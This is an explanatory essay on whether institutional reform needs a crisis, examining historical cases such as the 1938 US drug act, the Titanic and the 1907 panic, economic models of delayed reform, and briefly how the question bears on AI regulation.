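# Why a society may need a crisis before it reforms: disaster, deterioration and institutional change

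## What does it mean to say that reform needs a crisis?

In 1938 the United States Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, less than a year after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned patients across the country. Scholars of law, politics and economics have collected many similar cases in which a new law or agency followed serious harm. Many people have concluded that societies change their rules only when things have become very bad. This idea appears in the study of regulation, the economics of reform and the folklore of aviation safety. It is vague, however, because people who agree with it often mean different things by "crisis", "reform" and "needs".

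A crisis here means a situation that people widely see as intolerable or urgent. Some crises begin with a disaster, a sudden event that does great harm, such as a fire, a mass poisoning or a reactor accident. Others are the late stage of a deterioration, a gradual worsening with no single event to mark it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, gives an example of each. The gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, was a disaster. The thousands of birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused in Europe and Australia came to light slowly, and so were more like a deterioration.

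Carpenter and Sin also mention Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat industry that made it easier to pass the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Readers learned about conditions that already existed, so meat did not have to become more dangerous that year. A crisis is therefore partly a matter of perception, which makes it hard to measure. Mahmalat (2020), in *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform*, criticises economists for identifying crises by fixed thresholds, such as a given rate of inflation, when people in different places and periods disagree about what is intolerable. The opposite error is to treat the reform itself as proof that people had found the situation intolerable. Critics have objected that nothing could then refute the claim that reform needs a crisis.

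An institution is a lasting set of rules, or a body that makes or enforces them. The 1938 act is an institution, and so is the Food and Drug Administration, which enforces it. A reform is a deliberate and lasting change to institutions. A bad law counts as a reform if it lasts, but an emergency measure that lapses after a month does not. Whether a reform is an improvement is a separate question, though researchers sometimes combine the two. Mahmalat counts only prominent legislation that significantly changes a country's rules, which excludes laws that rename buildings. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Easterly and Drazen, 2001) instead looks at whether a country's economy performed better afterwards, a measure that treats reform as improvement.

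### Four claims

"Reform needs a crisis" can stand for at least four claims:

- Necessity: without a crisis, there is no reform.
- Sufficiency: a crisis always brings reform.
- Probability: a crisis makes reform more likely than it would otherwise be.
- Timing: a crisis only brings forward a reform that was coming anyway.

The timing claim contradicts the necessity claim, since a reform that was coming anyway did not need the crisis. Yet someone who says "it took a disaster" to get a law passed could mean either.

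One clear case of reform without a preceding crisis would refute the claim that reform needs a crisis. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a chapter in a book on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, offers as a candidate the Acid Rain Program of the 1990 Clean Air Act, which limited sulphur dioxide from American power stations. No crisis event set it off. A defender of the claim could reply that acid rain was a deterioration scientists had described for years, and that if enough people saw it as urgent by 1990, the program followed a crisis in the broad sense. A clean counterexample has to lack both a disaster and a deterioration that people widely found intolerable. It also has to be a large reform, or the defender will call it minor.

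A crisis that no reform followed would be a counterexample to the claim that a crisis is sufficient for reform, and such cases are easier to find. Balleisen and colleagues suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. They qualify the list with "perhaps", which is fair, because whether these cases count depends on how much change is considered significant and how long one waits for it.

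Mahmalat describes Lebanon in 2015 as a country in fiscal hardship and political paralysis, where only ten laws on internal affairs came into force. In November parliament nonetheless passed a controversial law against money laundering. The same politicians failed to pass a budget law, partly because they could not agree on who would bear the costs of reform. Since the crisis and the politicians were the same in both cases, hardship alone cannot explain why one bill passed and the other did not.

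Few people claim that any crisis is sufficient to bring reform. The more usual claim is that a *severe enough* crisis is. The economist Nouriel Roubini, whom Mahmalat quotes, argued that the push for deep financial reform faltered after 2008 because governments had handled the crash better than their predecessors handled the Depression. He thought breadlines and 25 percent unemployment would have made the calls for reform deafening. That may well be right, but the claim can be tested only if an observer can measure whether a crisis is "severe enough" before knowing whether reform came. Otherwise, any crisis that didn't bring reform could be dismissed as too mild.

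No single case can refute the probability claim, because it compares two rates:

P(reform | crisis) > P(reform | no crisis)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian finds 40 reforms that each came within two years of a crisis. If there were 200 crises altogether, reform followed only 20% of them. If 800 calm two-year periods produced 160 reforms, the rate in calm times was also 20%, and the crises made no difference. The 40 cases would be real but misleading, because the historian chose them for ending in reform and left out the crises that no reform followed. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases this way. They wanted to find out how regulation changes after a crisis, and their cases cannot settle whether a crisis makes change more likely.

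The answer may also depend on the kind of crisis. Easterly and Drazen found support for the claim in two measures, inflation and the black market premium, which is the gap between the official price of foreign currency and its street price. Countries where either was extreme did better afterwards than countries where it was moderately high. They found no similar pattern for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (a shortfall in a country's trade and income from abroad) or falling income per head.

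The timing claim is the hardest to test, because it concerns what would have happened without the crisis. Senators were already holding hearings on a food and drug bill in December 1933, almost four years before the sulfanilamide poisoning, so the poisoning did not create the proposal. But a bill that had waited that long might have eventually passed or been forgotten, and we cannot tell which from the hearings alone. Better evidence would come from similar places that never had the crisis. If they adopt the same reform a few years later, the timing claim looks right. If they still lack it decades later, the crisis did more than speed up the reform. Evidence that the crisis changed the reform's content would also count against the claim, because the law that passed would not be the one that had been coming.

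How much a disaster appears to affect reform depends on how long a researcher keeps watching. Suppose a reform has a 10% chance of passing in any calm year and a 50% chance in the year after a disaster (the numbers are again invented). Over that one year, the disaster multiplies the chance by five. Over thirty years, the chance is about 96% without the disaster, or 1 − 0.9^30, and about 98% with it, or 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^29. A researcher who stopped after one year would report strong support for the probability claim, while one who waited thirty years would find almost no effect, and both would be correct. When a reform passes may still matter as much as whether it passes, if the danger kills people every year or could cause irreversible harm in the meantime.

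### Where the idea comes from

By 2007 the idea was so familiar among scholars of regulation that Carpenter and Sin called it a "commonplace assertion", but they complained that hardly anyone had examined it. They cite the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, who described it as a story about where regulation comes from. In that story, the public learns from a dramatic event what an unrestrained market can do, and the outcry pushes elected officials to act. Rothenberg traced the story back at least as far as Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. It competes with capture theory, in which industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

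Bernstein, a political scientist, argued in the 1950s that regulatory commissions pass through a life cycle that begins with a long build-up of public distress before any statute appears. Downs, an economist, wrote in 1972 that the public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, then realises what solving it would cost, and then gradually loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared Downs's account with the record of organisational change in American government, and found that change peaked when public concern was at its height or immediately afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that reform needs a crisis, but it links change only to public concern, which can rise without a disaster.

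The best-known statement of the idea comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he complained of a "tyranny of the status quo" in private and especially governmental arrangements, and wrote that "only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." What people do in the crisis, he argued, depends on the ideas lying around at the time, so the job of thinkers like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until the politically impossible became inevitable.

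Taken literally, Friedman's "only" means that real change cannot happen without a crisis. In a lecture reported by Carolina Journal, the economist Edward Lopez argued that Friedman did not believe this and mainly wanted to stress the need for well-developed ideas. Lopez is probably right about the emphasis, since the passage builds up to a point about ideas, but Friedman still wrote "only", and people have repeated the sentence that way. The claim is also hard to test, because almost any alarm can count as a "perceived" crisis and a defender can dismiss almost any counterexample as not "real" change.

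Economists who study reform formalized this idea as the crisis hypothesis, the claim that economic crises make reform more likely. Mahmalat notes that Allan Drazen called it an "orthodoxy" of the field in 2000. A year later, Drazen and William Easterly published the mixed results described above. In their survey *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) still ranked the hypothesis among the most widely accepted concepts in political economics, but added that nobody yet fully understood how it works.

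The timing claim also appears in Drazen and Grilli's *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1993), which argued that a crisis can leave a country better off by ending a conflict sooner, because the delay was itself doing harm.

Engineers and pilots say that regulations are written in blood. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* applies the saying to aviation and calls the habit of acting only after fatal accidents a "tombstone mentality". One reason for this habit in the United States is that, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, presidents since the 1980s have required regulators to weigh the costs and benefits of every safety rule. In aviation, regulators do this largely by pointing to past deaths and arguing that the rule would prevent similar ones. The foundation gives a figure of about $6.4 million for the benefit of each life saved,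 so a rule that costs airlines $640 million would have to prevent about a hundred deaths to justify its cost. Without a record of deaths, a regulator has a much harder case to make. To that extent, the need for a disaster comes from a procedural requirement that a government could change.

### Three explanations, and why the question now concerns AI

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a crisis might lead to reform. The first is that each group holds out in the hope that another will pay for the reform, until a crisis makes waiting worse than giving in. The second is that officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, and a disaster makes one of them a priority. The third is that a crisis can weaken the groups that profit from the existing rules or strengthen the groups that want to change them.

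People who expect AI to transform society have taken up the question because many of them doubt that governments will act in time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a conversation with the head of an AI company who expected no effective government intervention before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor accident. According to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive regarded this as the best case because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Russell told NDTV much the same, explaining that such a disaster "would get governments to regulate". This is one unnamed person's forecast, reported second-hand. It also combines two of the four claims: that nothing short of a disaster will bring regulation, and that a disaster will. Anyone who counts on a warning shot (an event short of an irreversible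 catastrophe that shows a greater danger is coming) needs the second claim to be at least roughly true.

In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei (2026) accuses the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies of making no serious effort either to control AI or to spread its benefits beyond the super-wealthy. A loss of control could come as a disaster, while a widening gap between the people who profit from AI and everyone else would be a deterioration. Evidence about how societies respond to disasters may not apply to deterioration, or the reverse.

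## What happened in the disasters most often said to have produced reform?

The standard examples of reform after a crisis come from American drug law. Congress passed major acts in 1902, 1938 and 1962, each soon after medicines had killed or maimed children, and the FDA (Food and Drug Administration) describes this as a recurring pattern in its own history. New York's factory laws, the first treaty on safety at sea and the Federal Reserve followed a fire, a shipwreck and a bank panic, respectively. In each case, the disaster may only have sped up the reform if it had already been drafted, but probably contributed more if it had not.

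### Drug law before 1937

In the 1890s, laboratories began making diphtheria antitoxin by injecting horses with the toxin and collecting their serum. Doctors and journalists called for quality standards, but Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, writes that at the turn of the century "nothing lay on the table but talk." In 1901, a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave her the antitoxin as a precaution. Investigators traced the serum to a horse named Jim, which had since caught tetanus. Two officials had let some of Jim's contaminated serum be distributed anyway, and twelve more children died. Soon afterwards, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

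The medical society of the District of Columbia then proposed a bill, and Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July 1902. The Biologics Control Act required makers of serums and vaccines to have a federal licence. It followed quickly after the disaster, even though no draft had been ready beforehand. The Public Health Service had, however, been thinking of writing one. Junod found that the signing drew no comment or publicity, which makes it hard to attribute the law to a national outcry.

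The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 followed *The Jungle* and a magazine campaign rather than any one disaster. It banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, concluded that producers, consumers and officials had all tried to shape the act to their own benefit. According to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), it placed almost no positive requirements on manufacturers, so a label did not have to give the product's weight. Manufacturers also did not have to test a drug before selling it.

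### The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning and the 1938 act

In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, assembled a group to draft a replacement. One of its advisers, the law professor David Cavers, later gave a detailed history of the bill in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939), though he admitted that he was a biased judge. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and confessed afterwards that he had not read all of it.

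The bill had many opponents. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize a suspect product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on insecticide residues. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied hard to keep control of advertising.

The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it assembled an exhibition of products that the 1906 act had failed to stop. Reporters called it the Chamber of Horrors. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded women, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and Banbar, a weed extract for diabetics, whose maker had been acquitted in court. The public could see evidence of real injuries, but the bill still did not pass. The Senate approved a version in May 1935. The House rejected it in June 1936 by 190 votes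 to 70, because it would have given the FDA control over advertisements that affected health. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it for the rest of the year.

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, then found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tried the mixture on animals or looked up the published studies, several of which had reported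 that the solvent damaged the kidneys.

Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and FDA headquarters learned of them three days later. The agency assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the elixir. They checked thousands of sales slips, and one of them found a bottle on a dead man's grave. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 105 people, according to Wax (1995), *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The dead were 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many of the children had been taking the medicine for a sore throat.

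Selling an untested and lethal medicine was not a crime in 1937. The FDA could act against Massengill's elixir only because its label was false. "Elixir" properly means a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it, and more people would probably have died.

Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA and had helped to write the 1933 bill, used the case immediately. He complained that the law left him with a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He also reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for several years. A woman wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about her child's death and begged him to stop sales of such drugs. According to ACSH, an advocacy group, other mothers wrote too, and women's organisations rallied behind a strong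 law. Those organisations had been lobbying for the bill since 1933, so the deaths strengthened an existing campaign.

Cavers thought that the elixir disaster might well have happened even if Congress had already enacted any of the earlier versions of the food and drug bill, including the original. They would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir once people were dying, but none would have made Massengill prove it was safe before selling it. After the deaths, in the autumn of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep any drug "not generally recognized as safe" off the interstate market until the Secretary of Agriculture had cleared it. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate in May 1938, and a House committee put Chapman's into the main food and drug bill.

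The deaths seem to have helped the reformers very little in the older disputes. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, whose usual penalty was an order to stop. Apple growers then won a clause that let any of more than 80 federal district courts block a food or drug regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, told Congress that keeping the 1906 act would be better than passing the new one with that clause. The House passed the bill with the clause anyway on 1 June. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa.

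In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin study this act and use the term "tragedy narrative" for the story that public outcry forces officials to regulate. Cavers's evidence fits that story only in part. Officials had written the bill themselves, so they did not need to be forced, and he thought the public knew almost nothing about it. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. But according to the FDA's own history, a public outcry propelled the whole bill through Congress, and Ballentine agrees that the deaths hastened its passage.

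These accounts are easier to reconcile if we treat the act and its new-drug clause separately. Cavers wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The opponents wanted a weak law that would satisfy the public, and the fight was over how weak it would be. If he was right, the timing claim holds for the act as a whole. It does not hold for the new-drug clause, which was in none of the earlier bills and turned out to matter most. Wax describes how the clause moved the FDA from policing bad products to judging drugs before their release. Daniel Carpenter's later history of the agency documents how FDA officials worked to exploit such opportunities, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in Reason. The elixir disaster gave them a power they had not dared to ask for in 1933, when, as Cavers recalled, a licensing system seemed politically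 out of reach.

Like the elixir, dinitrophenol was a new drug that killed people, and the same officials wanted the same bill, but no law followed. A list of disasters chosen because reform followed would include the elixir and omit dinitrophenol.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The company had to show that the drug was safe but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says he was then interested in high prices and extravagant advertising. He introduced a bill on labelling and marketing.

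Doctors abroad had given thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and many of the women's babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it on the evidence the company had sent. In that sense the 1938 reform had worked, but the company had already given the drug to more than 1,200 American doctors for trials, and 17 deformed babies were born in the country. Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962, hoping to revive a bill that he later said had been losing momentum. The FDA drafted new safety provisions for the bill, both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

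The amendments required the FDA's positive approval before a drug could go on sale, and gave the agency 180 days to decide. They also required proof from controlled studies that a drug was effective. This second rule had little to do with the disaster, since, as *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, effectiveness was not an issue with thalidomide. Economists have argued ever since about how much harm the rule does by delaying medicines. Kefauver had started with prices, but the FDA's list of the main changes has only one item on them, a rule to stop companies from selling generic drugs as expensive products under new names.

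### The Triangle factory fire

On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Waist Company, a blouse factory near Washington Square in New York, killed 146 people, most of them women. The fire department's ladders reached only the seventh floor, and the workers who could not escape were on the ninth. Some of the exits there were locked, which was illegal, according to the US Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. So at least one rule that could have saved lives already existed, but nobody had enforced it. But no city agency had clear responsibility for factory safety and there were no clear fire regulations, the historian Richard Greenwald told Kiger in an article for History.com.

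Reformers had some proposals ready. Frances Perkins, later Secretary of Labor, had been lobbying the state legislature in Albany for a 54-hour working week for women and minors. Sprinklers and fire doors were on the market. But nobody had a comprehensive factory code ready for a vote, and after the fire campaigners asked for an investigation. Their timing was lucky, because the state capitol caught fire a few days after the factory. On 30 June the legislature created a Factory Investigating Commission and put two of its own most powerful members, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, in charge. The commission heard 472 witnesses, inspected 3,385 workplaces and drafted the bills itself.

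Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020) reproduces the commission's own list of the resulting laws, which has 31 entries for 1912 to 1914. (The Department of Labor counts 20 laws on health and safety.) Only about seven of the 31 concern fire. The others cover things like ventilation, washrooms, child labour in canneries, seats for women and, in 1914, a 54-hour week for women in shops. This breadth was deliberate. At the first public hearing, the commission's counsel, Abram Elkus, called unsanitary conditions a "less obvious but greater menace" than fire.

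The fire led to an investigation, which led to laws on dangers that had killed far more people without attracting much notice. The number of deaths can't be the whole explanation. A few years earlier, 354 coal miners had died at Monongah, West Virginia, without prompting a procession like the one after the fire, when 100,000 people marched up Fifth Avenue.

### The *Titanic*

British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, using a table from 1894. The largest emigrant steamer was then just under 13,000 tons, and the table's top category was "10,000 and upwards". The rules therefore required the *Titanic*, at 46,328 tons, to carry boats for only 962 people. It carried boats for 1,178, and had 2,201 people on board when it sank in April 1912.

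In *Board of Trade's Administration*, Lord Mersey, who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, asked why nobody had revised the table for 18 years. Sir Alfred Chalmers, nautical adviser to the Board of Trade (the ministry responsible) until 1911, answered that ships were getting stronger and that extra boats would need extra crew. He also thought it wrong for a ministry to impose rules on Atlantic travel "as long as the record was a clean one", in effect defending what pilots call the tombstone mentality.

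The Board of Trade was already revising its lifeboat rules when the *Titanic* sank. In February 1911 the minister told a member of parliament that he was referring them to an advisory committee (Hansard, 1911). One of the Board's surveyors drew up a scale that would have given the *Titanic* lifeboat places for everyone aboard on the night it sank, although he also proposed a large discount for ships with good watertight compartments. The committee's proposals, which appear in the inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, were much less demanding. They raised the basic requirement but exempted ships with efficient compartments and a radio from carrying the additional boats. The *Titanic* had a radio and probably met the standard for compartments, so the proposals could have required places for only 830 people, fewer than the existing rules did.

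This draft would have made matters worse. The Board's reply to the committee is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the Titanic sank, but Mersey was satisfied that officials had begun preparing it before they heard the news. The surveyor told the inquiry that he had changed his mind about the discount.

Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the Titanic sank. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* lists its main rules, including lifeboat places for everyone on board, an ice patrol and continuous radio watches on larger passenger ships. The Spectator (1914) found it remarkable that so many governments had agreed on such a technical subject in two months. The First World War then began, and only five of the 13 countries ratified the convention.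 *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the IMO, the UN agency for shipping, says the war prevented the convention from coming into force, while UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* says it officially took effect on 1 July 1915. Governments had to negotiate a new version in 1929.

### The panic of 1907

The United States had had no central bank since 1836, and its supply of cash could not expand when people wanted more of it. Every autumn farmers withdrew money to pay for the harvest, but banks could not simply print more notes, because the law made them buy government bonds to back each one. *The Currency*, a report for the New York Chamber of Commerce (Claflin, Vanderlip and colleagues, 1906), warned that because banks kept about one dollar in reserve for every four they owed to depositors, losing $100 million in reserves might force them to cut their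 loans and deposits by $400 million.

Their preferred remedy was a central bank under government control, with branches in the leading cities and a board appointed at least partly by the president. They submitted this proposal in October 1906, a year before the panic. Others were also calling for reform. The Minneapolis Fed's *Paul Warburg's Crusade to Establish a Central Bank in the United States* describes a plan that Warburg, a banker, published early in 1907, and a committee in New York had been calling for a more elastic currency since 1894.

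In October 1907 speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks connected with them and then on the Knickerbocker Trust Company, which stopped paying out on 22 October. The financier J. P. Morgan put together about $100 million in rescue money. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Fed, reports that the economy shrank by more than 10 percent in the recession around the panic. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* instead describes a shock on Wall Street in a generally prosperous country. These accounts differ on how bad the crisis that led to the Federal Reserve's creation was, which suggests that it will not be easy to test whether a crisis was "severe enough" to bring about reform.

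Congress responded in 1908 with a stopgap law and a National Monetary Commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island. The commission presented its plan in 1912. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic*, the plan failed largely because southern and western states saw Aldrich as embodying eastern wealth. President Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913, more than six years after the run on the Knickerbocker.

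Humpage (2023), in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*, calls the panic the "proximate factor" and traces the deeper cause to changes in banking that had been building since about 1890. By then small banks kept much of their reserves in a few large New York banks, which lent the money to stockbrokers. On this view the panic was the late stage of a deterioration, which would help explain why the panics of 1873 and 1893 produced no central bank, though reformers may simply have needed several failures to make their case.

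### How often was the reform already drafted?

| Disaster | Reform | Was there a draft beforehand? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin and vaccine, 1901 | Biologics Control Act, 1902 | No, only discussion | By the following July |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Yes, but without approval of new drugs | 8½ months |
| Thalidomide, in US news 1962 | Drug amendments, 1962 | Yes, aimed mainly at prices and marketing | 3 months from the press reports |
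| Triangle fire, 1911 | New York factory laws, 1912–14 | Isolated proposals, no general code | 1 to 3 years |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Safety of life at sea convention, 1914 | Yes, for British rules, but possibly weaker than the existing ones | 21 months |
| Panic of 1907 | Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | Yes, several plans | 6 years and 2 months |

A draft reform existed before the disaster in four of the six cases, but lawmakers did not enact any of the four unchanged. The common view that a disaster leads lawmakers to pass a reform that is already finished is therefore only partly right. In all six cases, someone had noticed the weakness and complained about it beforehand, and officials, legislators or an organised group were ready to respond to the disaster with a bill.

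Having a draft did not make reform faster, at least in this small, hand-picked set of cases. The antitoxin law passed within months without one, while the Federal Reserve had the most plans behind it and took the longest. Bankers and politicians broadly agreed that the country should pool its reserves, but the panic had not settled whether Wall Street, the small banks or the government would control the pool, and they spent most of the six years arguing over that.

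## Why would conflict over costs delay reform until a crisis?

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that long periods of peace and stability make a country harder to change. He reasoned that some groups have more incentive to organise than others. A tariff on steel might bring each of ten companies a million pounds a year while costing each household less than a pound. The companies will pay lobbyists to defend the tariff, but no household will find it worth fighting. Unions, cartels and professional associations form slowly, because each has to get its members to contribute. They rarely dissolve, so a stable country collects more of them every decade.

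Most of these groups are small compared with the economy, so they have little reason to care about the damage they do to it. If a group's members earn 1% of national income, they bear about 1% of any loss to the country, so a rule that brings them £1 million benefits them even if it costs the country almost £100 million. Olson expected such groups to block any reform that threatened their share. War, revolution or foreign occupation can destroy the groups, and the country can then change quickly until new ones form.

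His main evidence was the contrast between Germany and Japan, which lost the Second World War, and Britain, which was on the winning side. The Nazis had abolished independent trade unions in Germany, and the Allied occupiers broke up cartels and large industrial combines in both Germany and Japan. Both economies then grew very fast for a generation. Britain, which had gone without invasion or revolution for far longer, had kept its old craft unions and trade associations, and its economy grew much more slowly.

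The main objection is that West Germany and Japan would have grown fast anyway. Bombing had destroyed factories and housing, but most of the engineers and skilled workers survived, and both countries could copy American technology. A poor country with a skilled workforce can grow fast with or without cartels. Many of the old groups also came back. Japanese companies that the occupiers had separated formed new alliances in the 1950s, and growth continued. Olson's defenders can point out that both countries kept growing faster than Britain after repairing the war damage, but they were still catching up with the United States, which could also explain their faster growth. Britain also restricted its unions in the 1980s without having lost a war.

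Even if Olson was right about Germany and Japan, his account covers only upheavals that destroy the groups blocking reform. Most reforms pass while their opponents still exist, so someone must have given in. The economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen tried to explain why giving in takes so long.

### The war of attrition

France came out of the First World War with a huge budget deficit. Nearly everyone agreed that taxes had to rise, but the right wanted indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and the left wanted a tax on capital. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising everyone's income tax by 20 percent, and both sides rejected it. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while prices rose sharply and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré finally stopped the inflation in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924.

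Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, call this delay a textbook case of a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and bear the larger share of a cost. Biologists had used the same model for two animals fighting over a prize. In Alesina and Drazen's version, the country delays reform even though everyone is rational. They rejected the simpler explanation that countries wait until "things get really bad". Since everyone can see a deficit getting worse, that explanation requires some countries to be more irrational than others.

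The model has two groups, such as business and labour, and a government that cannot cover its spending with ordinary taxes. Until the groups agree on a reform, the government relies on inflation, which works as a badly designed tax. Each group pays half of this tax and suffers extra harm from inflation. Each group knows the size of its own extra harm but can only guess at the other's. Reform replaces inflation with ordinary taxes, which do no extra harm, but the group that concedes first pays more than half of them forever.

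Casella and Eichengreen (1996), in *Can Foreign Aid Accelerate Stabilisation*, give a simpler version of the model in which government spending stays constant. In that version, a group concedes at the moment when

θ + ½ − α = h × (2α − 1) / r

Here θ (theta) is the group's extra harm from inflation, as a share of the government's yearly bill, and ½ is its share of that bill before reform. After reform, the loser pays a share α (alpha), which is more than ½. The interest rate is r, and h is the chance per year that the other group concedes, given that it has not done so yet. The left side is what a group loses in a year by holding out instead of conceding. The right side is the chance that the other group concedes, multiplied by the value of winning.

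Suppose, for example, that the government's bill is 100 a year, the group that concedes will pay 60 and the other 40, and the interest rate is 5%. Winning is worth 20 a year forever, or 20/0.05 = 400 today. A group that loses 40 a year to inflation while it holds out also pays half the bill, for a total of 90 a year. It would pay 60 if it conceded, so waiting costs it 30 a year. It should hold out while the other group's chance of conceding is above 30/400, or 7.5% a year.

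That chance falls over time. The groups that inflation hurts most give in first, so each year that passes without a concession tells both sides that their opponent is tougher than they had hoped. If each group's loss could be anything from 20 to 60 a year, with every value equally likely, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Group's yearly loss to inflation | It concedes when the other's chance of conceding falls to | How long it waits |
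|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.5% a year | Not at all |
| 50 | 10% a year | 2.6 years |
| 40 | 7.5% a year | 7.3 years |
| 30 | 5% a year | 18.8 years |

If inflation costs one group 40 a year and the other 30, reform comes after 7.3 years and the first group pays the larger share. By then the two groups have lost about 430 in total, with later losses discounted at the interest rate. That is more than the 400 they were fighting over, even though neither group made a mistake given what it knew.

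Alesina and Drazen predict from their model that reform should take longer in a country where the burden will be very unequal, since each side gains more by holding out. If the split were even (α = ½), reform would come at once. Indexation, which raises wages and pensions automatically with prices, makes inflation easier to live with and so should delay reform. If the poor suffer more from inflation than the rich, they will concede first and pay more. The economist Robert Haig, whom they cite, found that Poincaré's programme of 1926 cut taxes on the richest and raised them on people of moderate means.

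In the table's example, a group gives in without a crisis. Inflation hurts each group as much in the seventh year as in the first, but the group that gives in has learned that its opponent is unlikely to. Casella and Eichengreen kept spending constant partly to show that a concession doesn't require a growing burden. In this model, a crisis usually affects only the timing of reform. If inflation in the example doubled every group's losses from the start, the group that waited 7.3 years would wait 3.2.

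A mild enough problem is an exception. Suppose inflation costs each group only 9 a year. Conceding would end that loss but raise a group's taxes by 10 a year, from 50 to 60, so neither group ever concedes. Reform then requires the situation to get worse or the terms to change. Alesina and Drazen suggest that this is why France settled its budget dispute in the 1920s, when inflation was high, but not in the 1930s, when prices were falling. The 1930s dispute lasted until the Second World War.

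Alesina and Drazen also note that successful stabilisations, meaning programmes that close a deficit and stop inflation, tend to come when one side has won politically. In France the right had consolidated its power in 1926, and Denmark began its successful programme in 1982 after a conservative government with a solid majority replaced a series of weak coalitions. In Britain the Conservatives dominated politics after the First World War and dealt with the deficit quickly, in a way that suited their voters. These cases suggest that a clear election result can end a war of attrition by showing both sides who is stronger, even if inflation is no worse than the year before. For this reason, Campos and Nugent argue in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* that political crises should do more than economic ones to bring about difficult reforms, and they have also tested this idea statistically.

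The creation of the Federal Reserve fits this pattern better than most of the disasters in the previous section. The six-year fight over who would control it ended after the 1912 elections gave one party the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### How a crisis can leave both sides better off

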